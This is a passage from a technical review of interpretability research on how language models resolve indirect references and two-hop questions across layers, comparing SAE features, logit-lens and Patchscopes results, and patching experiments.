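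Other features covered some of the gaps. One tended to be active near the word "brain", often where the "brain sciences" feature was not. Several features in one layer can therefore each cover part of a concept, even if only one of them is labeled with it. All of these features come from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, so the test doesn't show whether misses become rarer in later layers. It also has no result for an individual named entity, because the filtering found too few texts about the Golden Gate Bridge.

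Sensitivity also depends on an SAE's width, which is the number of features it has. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as width increased in seven SAE designs. Their largest SAEs, with up to a million features, all used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so this work doesn't compare depths either. Comparisons between layers should therefore use SAEs of the same width. Otherwise, a late feature might respond to more descriptions only because its SAE is narrower.

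### Comparing names with descriptions layer by layer

Language models can usually work out what a description refers to. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of objects and asked for the matching words. The model was exactly right 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. Scrambling the word order of the descriptions hurt its predictions, which suggests that it uses how the words fit together, not just their individual associations. The study doesn't show at which layer this happens.

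Studies of two-hop questions decode unnamed bridge entities layer by layer, but the closest test of the depth hypothesis compares descriptions with names. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) used 200 everyday objects and three small open models. Each prompt described an object without naming it and ended just before the name, at the word "called". At every layer, the study compared the state at "called" with the model's state for the name itself. It ranked the true name against ten control names of similar familiarity and length, and scored each item as one divided by the true name's rank. A perfect average score is 1, and guessing gives 0.27.

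To test whether the state at "called" could help produce the name, the study also patched it into a prompt with no useful description. It then measured the change in the name's log-probability compared with patching in states from descriptions of other objects.

| Model | Similarity score, halfway through the layers | Similarity score, three quarters through | Patching gain, halfway | Patching gain, three quarters through |
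|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 4.58 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 5.73 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 13.11 |

A gain of 4.58 makes the name almost 100 times as likely, while a gain of 0.11 makes it about 12% more likely. Both measures therefore rise sharply in the third quarter of the network, as the depth hypothesis predicts. However, much of the late gain reflects the kind of object rather than the specific object. The gains three quarters of the way through were only 0.70, 0.81 and 4.28 when measured against patching from the description of a closely related object.

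Part of the rise may come from information moving between tokens. When Cárdenas Piepereit copied the states at all of the description's tokens instead of the one at "called", the pattern reversed. Across the models and types of description, gains over unrelated descriptions were 6.8 to 16.6 halfway through the layers, but only 0.9 to 3.9 three quarters of the way through. Plausibly, the description's tokens hold the useful information in the middle layers, and attention then carries it to the last token. In that case, a feature at the last token would start responding late even if the model had already resolved the description at other tokens.

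A third measure, which used *Patchscopes* to turn the states into words, stayed near chance in two of the models and was only modestly above it in the third. More importantly for the hypothesis, the study measured whole states rather than SAE features, and it tested objects such as tools rather than particular people or places. The study makes the hypothesis more plausible, but no published study appears to have run the same comparison on features.

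### Other reasons for similar features at different depths

A model could have Texas features at many depths even if they all respond to the same references. The residual stream gets longer with depth, which is why Balagansky and colleagues had to rescale features before matching them. Each layer of a typical transformer normalises the stream before reading it, so if the stream doubles in length while its Texas component stays the same, later layers read a Texas signal half as strong. Later Texas features may only restore that signal's strength. Ameisen and colleagues call this pattern amplification and found it in transcoders trained separately for each layer, including a chain of Copenhagen features on an analogy prompt.

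A later feature could also appear better at detecting indirect references simply because the residual stream grows with depth. The model's layers normalise the stream before reading it, but an SAE reads it without that normalisation, so a weak response to "the state containing Dallas" might fall below the threshold at layer 5 and above it at layer 20 just because all activations are larger. Responses to false descriptions would probably grow too, so they are a useful comparison.

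Some late features help predict the next word instead of tracking what the text is about. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that the number of features in Gemma-3-4B related to the upcoming noun rose from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift in Gemma 2 2B among features active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Early ones tend to track position in the text, middle ones its meaning, and the last ones the output. For example, one feature at layer 25 affects words that begin with R.

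A late "Texas" feature could therefore be a feature for producing the word "Texas". It would respond to a description when the answer is "Texas", but not necessarily when the model needs Texas only as a step towards "Austin". This objection applies to the results of Cárdenas Piepereit, because at "called" the model is about to produce the name. One check counts partly against the objection. In the middle layers, turning the states directly into next-word predictions identified the name much less well than the similarity score did, so the similarity is not only a sign of the coming word.

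The third alternative is that SAEs split one concept by context. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, notes that SAEs contain clusters of features that seem to represent similar concepts but activate in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. One layer could likewise contain one Texas feature for names and another for descriptions. A researcher who happened to pick the first from an early layer and the second from a late one would mistake this difference for an effect of depth.

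Some features change meaning from one text to another. Sun and colleagues describe a pair in layer 12 that separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered with pairs like this and had a language model judge whether the new text matched the pair's earlier examples. For the pairs with the clearest effects, 2–5% of judgements were unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53–80% when they came from other texts. In a passage about Texas, such a feature could respond to both the name and a description without representing Texas in other passages, so a test needs many unrelated passages.

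### Do names and descriptions share a direction?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give a theoretical reason to expect names and descriptions to look alike inside a model. Two parts of a transformer read the residual stream linearly. One is the step in which an attention head copies information between positions, and the other is the unembedding, which turns the final state into scores for possible next tokens. Let $W$ be the matrix for either one. Suppose it has to extract a concept such as France from every context that expresses it, including "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Then there is a vector $\phi$ such that

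$$\phi^{T}W h(c)=g(f(c))$$

for every context $c$. Here $h(c)$ is the model's state, $f(c)$ is the concept that the context expresses, and $g$ gives each concept a number. Writing $w_f=W^{T}\phi$, any two contexts that express the same concept must have the same value of $w_f\cdot h(c)$, so their states can differ only at right angles to $w_f$. The paper goes on to argue that the state for the token "France" itself supplies the direction to look for, so researchers could find descriptions of France without any labelled examples.

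To test this, Saurez and colleagues compared the state for each class name with the average state for examples that do not contain the name, in each attention head of LLaMA3-8B. On four datasets, the examples were closer to the right name than to the others in 86–98% of heads. Using only the names for reference, the best head matched 80% of company descriptions to the right one of four companies, and 59% of fruit descriptions to the right one of four fruits. They also trained SAEs on examples without the class names. Of the 32 strongest features on the class name, 15 for mammals and 25 for reptiles were also among the 32 most frequent features on the examples.

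The theorem assumes that the concept is linearly readable in every context that expresses it. The depth hypothesis is about the layer at which this becomes true for a description. Both could be right, because "the state containing Dallas" might end up in the same direction as "Texas", but only in later layers. The accuracy results don't show at which layer this happens, because they cover only the best head for each task.

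The theorem also may not imply a shared direction. Two states can agree along $w_f$ and still point in very different directions overall, so using the name's state as a guide to descriptions requires a further assumption. Some of the datasets are also weak tests of this. A description such as "the state containing Dallas" has to pick out one entity, but one dataset groups animal species under classes such as "mammal", and another matches quotations to their authors. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may not cover features that work by changing where attention heads read.

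There is better evidence that an entity's own state contains the information needed for a one-step description. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps from entities' states to their parents' states, such as from Osaka to Japan. They fitted the maps for locations on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right parent 68% of the time. Changing the states along the resulting directions made the model prefer a chosen wrong parent, such as Japan for the Indian city of Silvassa, 67% of the time.

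A model's state at "Dallas" may already contain "part of Texas" in a form that a single feature can detect. That would make "the state containing Dallas" fairly easy to detect, perhaps well before the late layers. But that feature would also respond to "the mayor of Dallas", which doesn't refer to Texas, so a test has to separate responses to the reference from responses to the city.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

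A suitable experiment would start with several hundred entities that have recognisable features at many layers, in SAEs of the same width and similar sparsity. For each entity, the researcher would write a name, a nickname, several one-step descriptions and several nested descriptions. The researcher would also use a separate prompt to check that the model can identify the entity from each description, since a feature can't be expected to respond to a reference that the model never resolves.

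Each true description needs close controls:

- A false description changes the entity, as in "the state containing Chicago".
- A crossed pair, such as the Louisiana and New Mexico descriptions with their states swapped, tests the parallelogram constraint.
- A phrase such as "the mayor of Dallas" keeps the city but drops the reference to Texas.

The references should appear in one set of sentences where the entity is not the next word, such as "She moved to the state containing Dallas in 1990," and in a second set where the entity is the next word. The researcher would record activations at the last token of each reference and at the next few tokens, to compare a late response at one position with an earlier response at another.

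For each layer $\ell$ and type of reference $k$, the response rate is the share of references that activate at least one of the layer's features for that entity:

$$R_\ell(k)=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{n=1}^{N_k}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{i\in F_\ell(e_n)}f_i(n)>\theta_\ell\right]$$

Here $F_\ell(e_n)$ is the set of features for entity $e_n$, and $f_i(n)$ is the highest activation of feature $i$ on reference $n$ at the recorded tokens. The researcher would choose each threshold $\theta_\ell$ so that the same small share of false descriptions, perhaps 5%, exceeds it at every layer. Otherwise, the response rate could rise simply because the residual stream grows. Choosing the features from separate passages that include both names and descriptions would avoid favouring features that respond only to names.

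| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Later layers resolve harder references | Responses to names begin first, then responses to one-step descriptions, then responses to nested ones |
| Later features re-amplify a signal | Later features respond to the same references as earlier ones |
| Late features prepare the output word | Responses to descriptions rise late only where the entity is the next word |
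| SAEs split the concept by context | Single features miss descriptions, but each layer's features together cover them about equally well |
| Features detect a related entity | "The mayor of Dallas" activates Texas features about as often as "the state containing Dallas" |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A late feature might both resolve nested descriptions and help produce the word "Texas". The rise would then appear in both sets of sentences but be larger where "Texas" comes next. The researcher would also repeat the measurement with SAEs trained from different random seeds.

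## Where in the network is the middle entity of a two-hop question worked out?

If depth limits which references a feature can detect, a Texas feature can respond to "the state containing Dallas" only from the layer where the model has connected that description with Texas onward. Studies of two-hop questions have looked for this layer, mostly by examining hidden states rather than features. A hidden state is the whole residual stream vector at one layer and token, and SAE features at that layer are computed from it.

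Two of these studies seem to contradict each other. One finds the bridge entity in early layers and the answer in later ones, while the other reports answers that become readable before the bridge entity does. Both results depend on how researchers read an entity out of a vector.

### Reading an entity from a hidden state

A model normally converts only its final hidden state into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state $x^{\ell}$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

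$$p^{\ell}=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(x^{\ell})\right)$$

Here $\text{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. If "Texas" gets a high probability at the "Dallas" position, the state already resembles one that would make the model write "Texas".

The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that middle layers represent words in the same directions as the last layer. This assumption can fail badly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer and does better. The Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also corrects for changes between layers. So if the plain logit lens shows no sign of Texas at layer 5, that is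 weak evidence that the information is missing.

*Patchscopes* uses the model itself to translate its hidden states into text. To identify an entity, the researcher writes a prompt that gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with the placeholder "x". The researcher then replaces the state at "x" with the state under study and lets the model continue the text. If the continuation is about Texas, the state counts as encoding Texas. The logit lens is the special case in which the researcher inserts the state after the last layer, so no further layers process it. Inserting it earlier lets the remaining layers process it, which helps with interpreting states from early layers.

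But those remaining layers can also add information. A hidden state that represents only Dallas might produce "Dallas is a city in Texas". If the scoring accepts the name anywhere in the text, Texas counts as decoded even though the original run had not worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, show how much the decoding model can contribute. They trained a Llama model on facts about invented people, then used *Patchscopes* to decode its states with a model that lacked that training. This recovered none of the facts. When they reversed the roles, so that only the decoding model had learned the facts, accuracy was 24–50%. Some of these hits were probably luck, because each question had at most ten possible answers and the method had one try per target layer. In the two-hop studies,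 the same model produces and decodes the states, so the decoded knowledge does belong to the model being studied, but the model may not have used it by the layer in question.

Even an accurate reading shows only that the information is present. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens. Only an intervention such as patching can show that the model uses the bridge entity.

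### An early test of each hop

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two hops separately in three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge, or middle, entity is Stevie Wonder.

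For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the last token of the description and recorded the log-probability of the first token of the bridge's name:

$$\text{EntRec}^{\ell}=\log p^{\ell}(\text{first token of the bridge's name})$$

They compared this recall score with the score for a description of someone else. One comparison changed the song, giving "the singer of 'Thriller'", and the other changed the relation, giving "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". By chance alone, the original description would score higher half the time.

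Changing the relation is a stricter test than changing the song title. If the title alone makes the model recall Stevie Wonder, "the singer of 'Superstition'" will produce stronger recall of him than "the singer of 'Thriller'", even when the model ignores the word "singer". "A plagiarist of 'Superstition'" keeps the title, so the title alone can't explain stronger recall with the original phrase.

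For the second hop, Yang and colleagues compared the model's predictions $p_2$ for the two-hop prompt with its predictions $p_1$ for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their consistency score is higher when the two are more alike:

$$\text{Cnst}=-\tfrac12 H(p_2,p_1)-\tfrac12 H(p_1,p_2)$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts the other. They then nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

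$$\hat x^{\ell}=x^{\ell}+\alpha\,\nabla_{x^{\ell}}\text{EntRec}^{\ell}$$

A prompt counted as evidence for the second hop if a tiny increase in $\alpha$ also raised the consistency score. The chance rate is again 50%, and a test on a model with random weights confirmed this. The table gives the rate at the best layer for each test.

| Model | Recall higher than with another song | Recall higher than with another relation | More recall raises consistency |
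|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

The evidence is stronger for the first hop than for the second, and only the first-hop evidence grows with model size. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded on at most 46% of prompts with the song changed and 38% with the relation changed, compared with 25% expected by chance. Results varied widely between types of prompt. Prompts asking for the national anthem of a country identified by its president gave strong evidence of both hops at every model size.

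The experiment shows that the first hop often happens, but it gives weaker evidence about where in the network it happens. In the 7B model, the song comparison peaked at layer 31, the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction for the next word. The peak may therefore show only that "Stevie" is a plausible continuation of "the singer of 'Superstition'". The second-hop test records only the direction of the effect, so a 64% success rate doesn't mean that the bridge strongly influenced 64% of the answers.

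### The bridge in early layers, the answer in later ones

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used *Patchscopes* to look for the bridge entity and the answer at every layer. Their dataset has 82,020 two-hop queries, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They looked mainly at two positions, the last token of the source entity ("Imagine") and the last token of the prompt ("is").

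They first removed queries that a model could answer by a shortcut. A model that completed "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono" might just be producing a popular name, and one that gave the same answer for "The spouse of Imagine is" might be associating the song directly with her. From the remaining queries they drew two samples for each model. In the correct cases, the model got both the first hop and the full query right. In the incorrect cases, it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the full query wrong.

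They inserted the state from each layer into every layer of the *Patchscopes* prompt and generated three texts each time. They counted the right entity as found if at least one of the three texts was about it. Each table cell gives the share of cases in which they found the entity and the mean layer at which it first appeared.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge at source entity, correct cases | Bridge at source entity, incorrect cases | Answer at last token, correct cases | Answer at last token, incorrect cases |
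|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 9.1 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 47%, layer 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 48%, layer 7.4 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 33%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 57%, layer 29.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 50%, layer 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 78%, layer 4.9 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 65%, layer 13.6 |
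| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 61%, layer 6.3 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 52%, layer 17.2 |

In every model tested, the middle entity appears at the source entity in an earlier layer than the answer appears at the last token. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers identify "the performer of Imagine" as John Lennon, middle layers carry this information to the end of the prompt, and later layers retrieve his spouse.

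To check the middle step, they blocked the last token from attending to the source entity, seven layers at a time, and tested whether the answer changed. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last token. At least one of their methods found information passing between the two positions in 78–97% of correct cases, typically around layers 10 to 15 in the smaller models. The blocking result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because blocking removes everything the last token gets from "Imagine", including the identity of the song. A model that went straight from the song to Yoko Ono would also fail.

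The gap between the hops also varies a lot. In LLaMA 3 70B, the bridge first appears about 34% of the way through the layers and the answer about 38% of the way through, so the two hops don't seem to take up half the network each. In 33–65% of the cases where the model answered incorrectly, *Patchscopes* found the right answer at the last token. Either the model had the answer and failed to use it, or the decoding prompt supplied part of the reasoning.

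In correct cases for LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models, the bridge entity first appears at the last token in a later layer, on average, than the answer does, which complicates the early-then-late account. In LLaMA 3 70B, the mean layer is 35.2 for the bridge and 30.7 for the answer. Each average covers only the cases where that entity appeared, so the two may describe different queries. Still, they don't suggest that "John Lennon" must be readable at the last token before the model can produce "Yoko Ono" there. Attention might instead copy a fact about Lennon's spouse directly from the earlier position.

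### Back-patching

If late layers have to perform the second hop, they may lack the knowledge that early layers have. Biran and colleagues tested this idea by back-patching. They ran a query, saved the hidden state from a later layer, and ran the same query again with that state inserted at the same token in an earlier layer. The saved state then passed through some of the layers a second time.

Back-patching could correct 32–66% of the incorrect cases at the source entity and 36–62% at the last token, depending on the model. The last token worked slightly better for the LLaMA models, and the source entity did for Pythia. Successful patches at the last token usually moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones.

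These rates count a query as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs and the 80-layer model has more than 3,000, and nobody knows in advance which will succeed. The result shows that the model often contains what it needs to answer, but not that any single change would fix half of its mistakes. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical way to answer questions.

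*Patchscopes* includes a similar experiment on 46 questions for which Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on LLaMA, knew both facts. One example asks for the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script. The researchers took the state from the end of the company's description and inserted it just before the description, next to "The current CEO of". Accuracy rose from about 20% to 50%, again counting a question as correct if any pair of layers worked, compared with 36% when the model was asked to think step by step. This supports the view that the state, which probably represents Microsoft in this example, contains the bridge in a form the model can use when the state is placed where it can be treated like a name.

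### When the answer appears before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the *Patchscopes* test to longer chains. They tested GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. Their main analysis covers questions that the model answered correctly both in full and hop by hop. For GPT-J, only 42 four-hop questions met this condition.

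The strict early-then-late account predicts that the first bridge entity appears at the source entity in an earlier layer than the final answer does at the last token. Liu and colleagues call the opposite order layer-order inversion. The table gives the mean earliest layer at which each entity appears, before any filtering.

| Model and number of hops | First bridge at the source entity | Final answer at the last token |
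|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.61 | 4.24 |

Only Llama 3's four-hop questions show an inversion on average. For these questions, the inversion is more striking at the last token, where the three bridges, in chain order, first appear at mean layers 19.43, 13.18 and 6.08, and the answer at 4.24. A step-by-step computation at that token would produce the opposite order.

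GPT-J's results on two-hop questions do not provide a clear further counterexample. At the source entity, the answer first appears at layer 3.81 on average, before the bridge at 4.35, but this comparison uses the same early token for both entities, which is not how Liu and colleagues define inversion. The difference also disappears when they filter the generated texts.

The generated texts were filtered because states from early layers can produce almost random text, which may mention a common country or city that happens to be correct. Both filters measure how similar each text is to the question and discard the least similar 90%. The global filter ranks texts across the whole dataset, and the local filter ranks them within each question. For GPT-J's two-hop questions, the global filter moves the bridge to layer 5.27 and the answer to layer 5.55, while the local filter moves them to layers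 4.91 and 4.86. In Llama 3's four-hop questions, the inversion remains but shrinks from 1.37 layers to 0.78 with the local filter and 0.17 with the global filter.

Averages can also hide the order in which entities appear in individual questions. In Llama 3, the answer appeared strictly before the first bridge in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. These shares include only questions where both entities appeared, which was 42% of the two-hop set, 56% of the three-hop set and 42% of the four-hop set. The increase with longer chains is too large to be sampling error, but it could come from the questions themselves. If the answers to longer chains are more often common names, random early text will mention them more often. Repeating the measurement with a wrong answer of the same kind and popularity would show how much of the increase this explains.

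Liu and colleagues propose that early MLP layers recall many related facts at once, with different probabilities, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the relevant ones. Recall happens at every token, so the last token can start to favour a likely answer before the model has worked through the chain. They compare this early signal to intuition.

They also tested whether the signal affects the answer. First they added noise to the source entity's embedding and saved the resulting activations. Then they ran the original question and replaced one activation at a time with its noisy version:

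$$IE(i,\ell)=P_{\text{clean}}(\text{answer})-P_{\text{patched}}^{(i,\ell)}(\text{answer})$$

A larger value means the activation at token $i$ and layer $\ell$ matters more. Early activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the source entity in GPT-J, especially in longer chains, but much less in Llama 3.

This pattern fits the proposal poorly, because the average inversion occurs in Llama 3, where early activity at the last tokens has little influence on the answer. In GPT-J, where that activity does matter, the average order is as expected. The test also doesn't show which entity an important activation represents. Liu and colleagues describe their interpretation of the signal as a hypothesis and did not test larger models.

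### Why the two accounts differ

On two-hop questions, both studies find the bridge at the source entity, on average, several layers before the answer at the last token. They also use the same *Patchscopes* prompt and the same low threshold of one suitable text. They disagree mainly about chains of three and four hops, which Biran and colleagues did not test.

Both studies examined Llama 3 8B on two-hop questions and found the bridge entity at an earlier layer than the answer, but the exact layers differed. Biran and colleagues first found the bridge at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at 13.5, while Liu and colleagues found them at 4.61 and 10.11. The difference probably comes from the questions and how each group selected them. A figure such as "layer 9" is specific to the model, dataset and scoring rule used.

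The threshold itself can create early hits. Li and colleagues tested how well *Patchscopes* identifies athletes' sports. Accuracy averaged 73% over 15 source layers when a correct answer from any target layer counted, but it was 16% with one source layer and one target layer. Reporting an "earliest layer" also selects the most favourable result across source layers, so a single text that is correct by chance can determine it.

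Token position also matters because a state can reflect only the words up to its own token. In Biran and colleagues' example, "the performer of" comes before "Imagine", so the state at "Imagine" can identify John Lennon as the performer. MQuAKE phrases its questions in several ways. If a question names the source entity before the relation, the state at that entity can contain only facts associated with it. Finding the bridge entity there would show only that the model associates the two entities, not that it has used the relation to identify the bridge.

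The studies also differ in how they exclude shortcuts. Liu and colleagues require the model to know every fact in the chain, but they don't use anything like Biran and colleagues' two shortened prompts. A model might know every step and still go directly from the source entity to the answer. An early answer would then be unsurprising and would reveal little about how models reason when they do use the bridge entity.

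The shortened prompts may still miss some shortcuts, because they catch only direct associations between the source entity and the answer that are strong enough to produce the answer without the first relation. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, argue that Biran and colleagues overlook such associations. That criticism seems too strong, since "The spouse of Imagine is" tests for them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed any question whose source entity and answer appeared together in any document in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. Models still answered some of the remaining questions, and their hidden states contained the bridge entity more often for the kinds of question they answered well. This is good evidence that the bridge is part of real two-hop reasoning, though it doesn't settle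 the order of the layers for longer chains.

Back-patching doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because both predict that moving late information to early layers will help. Biran and colleagues say it works because the second hop gets access to knowledge in earlier layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the inserted state strengthens early recall of the answer.

### Does depth track the number of hops?

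In the simplest version of the depth hypothesis, each hop has its own group of layers, so a model needs more layers for every added hop. Biran and colleagues' results fit this for two hops. So do those of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), which places the transition between the hops at layer 5 in a model trained on two-hop data.

Liu and colleagues' results do not fit this account. In Llama 3, the answers to four-hop questions first appear at layer 4.24 on average, well before the answers to two-hop questions, at layer 10.11. If an answer's first appearance marked the end of the reasoning, longer chains would take fewer layers, which is hard to believe. The first appearance more plausibly reflects a loose association. The same study finds that the answer becomes much easier to decode at the last token in deeper layers, so late appearances are more reliable than the occasional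 early ones.

No study from 2026 appears to have replicated the inversion directly. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides the closest later evidence, from two much larger open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of its tasks gives the model a chain of equations, such as $ab=51$ and $da=2ab-21$, then asks "what is $3da-79$?" The model has to get from 51 to 102, then to 81, 243 and finally 164. It is very unlikely to have learned to associate 51 with 164 from its training data, so an early guess is much less likely than with facts about famous people.

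When DeepSeek V3 answered immediately, the logit lens showed these values at the answer position, from the starting values in earlier layers to the answer in later ones. With 25 dots added before the answer, the values kept the same layer order but were spread across the dots.

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what it stores at such filler tokens. They replaced the stored activations at 100 dots with those from a question with a different middle value. The answer that fitted the new value rose from a typical rank of 236 among possible tokens to 15, and the model gave that answer in 6% of cases.

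 Stored intermediate values therefore influence the result, although they rarely determine it alone.

In a second task, the model must add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. With filler, DeepSeek V3's hidden states contained both numbers even when its answer was wrong, but not the sum. Finding both facts in a hidden state therefore doesn't show that the model has combined them.

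These results suggest a narrower version of the depth hypothesis, in which later steps become readable in later layers if each step depends on the previous result and the model can't use an association to bypass the steps. When the entities are already associated, a faint trace of the answer can appear early, regardless of the number of hops. Weak activity of a Texas feature at "Dallas" in an early layer could therefore come from the city's association with Texas.

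## Why do models fail two-hop questions when they know both facts?

A model may know that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, yet fail to name the capital of the state containing Dallas unless it writes out the middle step. Researchers call this the compositionality gap, and recent models still have it. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on chains of facts that each model could state one by one. With written reasoning turned off, the models answered only 37–64% of the two-hop questions correctly.

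### When the bridge entity appears too late

One possible explanation is that the model identifies the intermediate entity too late, after the layers that could use it have run. Suppose a 24-layer model looks up state capitals only in layers 10 to 15, and it is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the residual stream represents Texas by layer 9, layers 10 to 15 can read it and add Austin. If Texas appears only at layer 18, those layers have already run. Layers 19 to 24 can read Texas but hold no facts about capitals, so the model can't retrieve Austin in that pass.

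Writing "Texas" solves the problem because the word then enters the next forward pass at the first layer. Extra tokens without content don't solve it directly, because at layer 12 a later token can attend only to what earlier tokens held before layer 12. It can't use something that first appeared at layer 18. The success of back-patching, which moves a late state to an earlier layer, fits this explanation.

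Lateness alone, though, should make models fail only some of the time. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that if models spread facts evenly over their layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time. Accuracy should then be around 50%, or higher if models store some facts in several places.

### Where small models store the second fact

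In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained 8-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. In the main experiment, there were 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The model saw all 40,000 facts individually, along with two-hop questions built from 95% of them. The remaining 5% were isolated facts, which appeared in no two-hop question.

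After about 14,000 steps, the model had memorised its training questions but correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions about combined facts. Accuracy on these new questions approached 100% only after about 50 times as much training, a delay known as grokking. On questions that joined two isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues read the hidden states with the logit lens and swapped in activations from slightly altered questions. By layer 5, the model had found the bridge entity, and the layers above then retrieved the second fact. Since the model stores single facts in its lower layers, the upper layers need a second copy. Training encourages that copy only if a fact appears as the second step of some question. For isolated facts, the bridge entity was still present at layer 5, but the upper layers had no copy of the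 second fact, and the lower layers that stored it had already run.

A second task supports this account. When the model had to compare an attribute of two entities, such as their ages, it could look up both values in parallel in the lower layers. On this task it did generalise to isolated facts.

### More hops need more data

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the test to four hops in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. Their larger dataset has 500 people in five groups of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "teacher", to people in the next group. They trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on all the facts and a sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", then tested it on new questions.

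| Hops | Training questions | Accuracy | Accuracy with half as many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 99.9% | – |
| 3 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% |

Most of the growth in the training data needed comes from the number of possible combinations of relations, which rises 20-fold with each hop. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for the four-hop task. Training on easier questions first also cut the data needed for four hops from 100 times the two-hop amount to 5 times.

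They then tested which layers of the four-hop model use each hop's entity. For each hop, they chose a second question that differed from the original only in that hop's entity. They copied the second question's state at the last token into the original run, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

Changing the first entity had the largest effect at layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3. Later entities mattered at even deeper layers. The order may be clearer than in Liu and colleagues' four-hop questions because these people are invented, so they have no associations from real text that could make an answer readable early.

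Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers $L$ that a model needs for $k$ hops in the worst case:

$$L\ge\frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ the width of the residual stream and $H$ the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that attention patterns don't depend on the starting entity. Attention then has to bring the final tokens a compressed description of all the relations, and each layer can carry only a limited number of bits. With 16-bit values and GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 12 heads, $8pdH$ is about 1.2 million, so the bound requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The patching results are much better evidence that depth matters for chains of realistic length.

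### Combining facts learned separately

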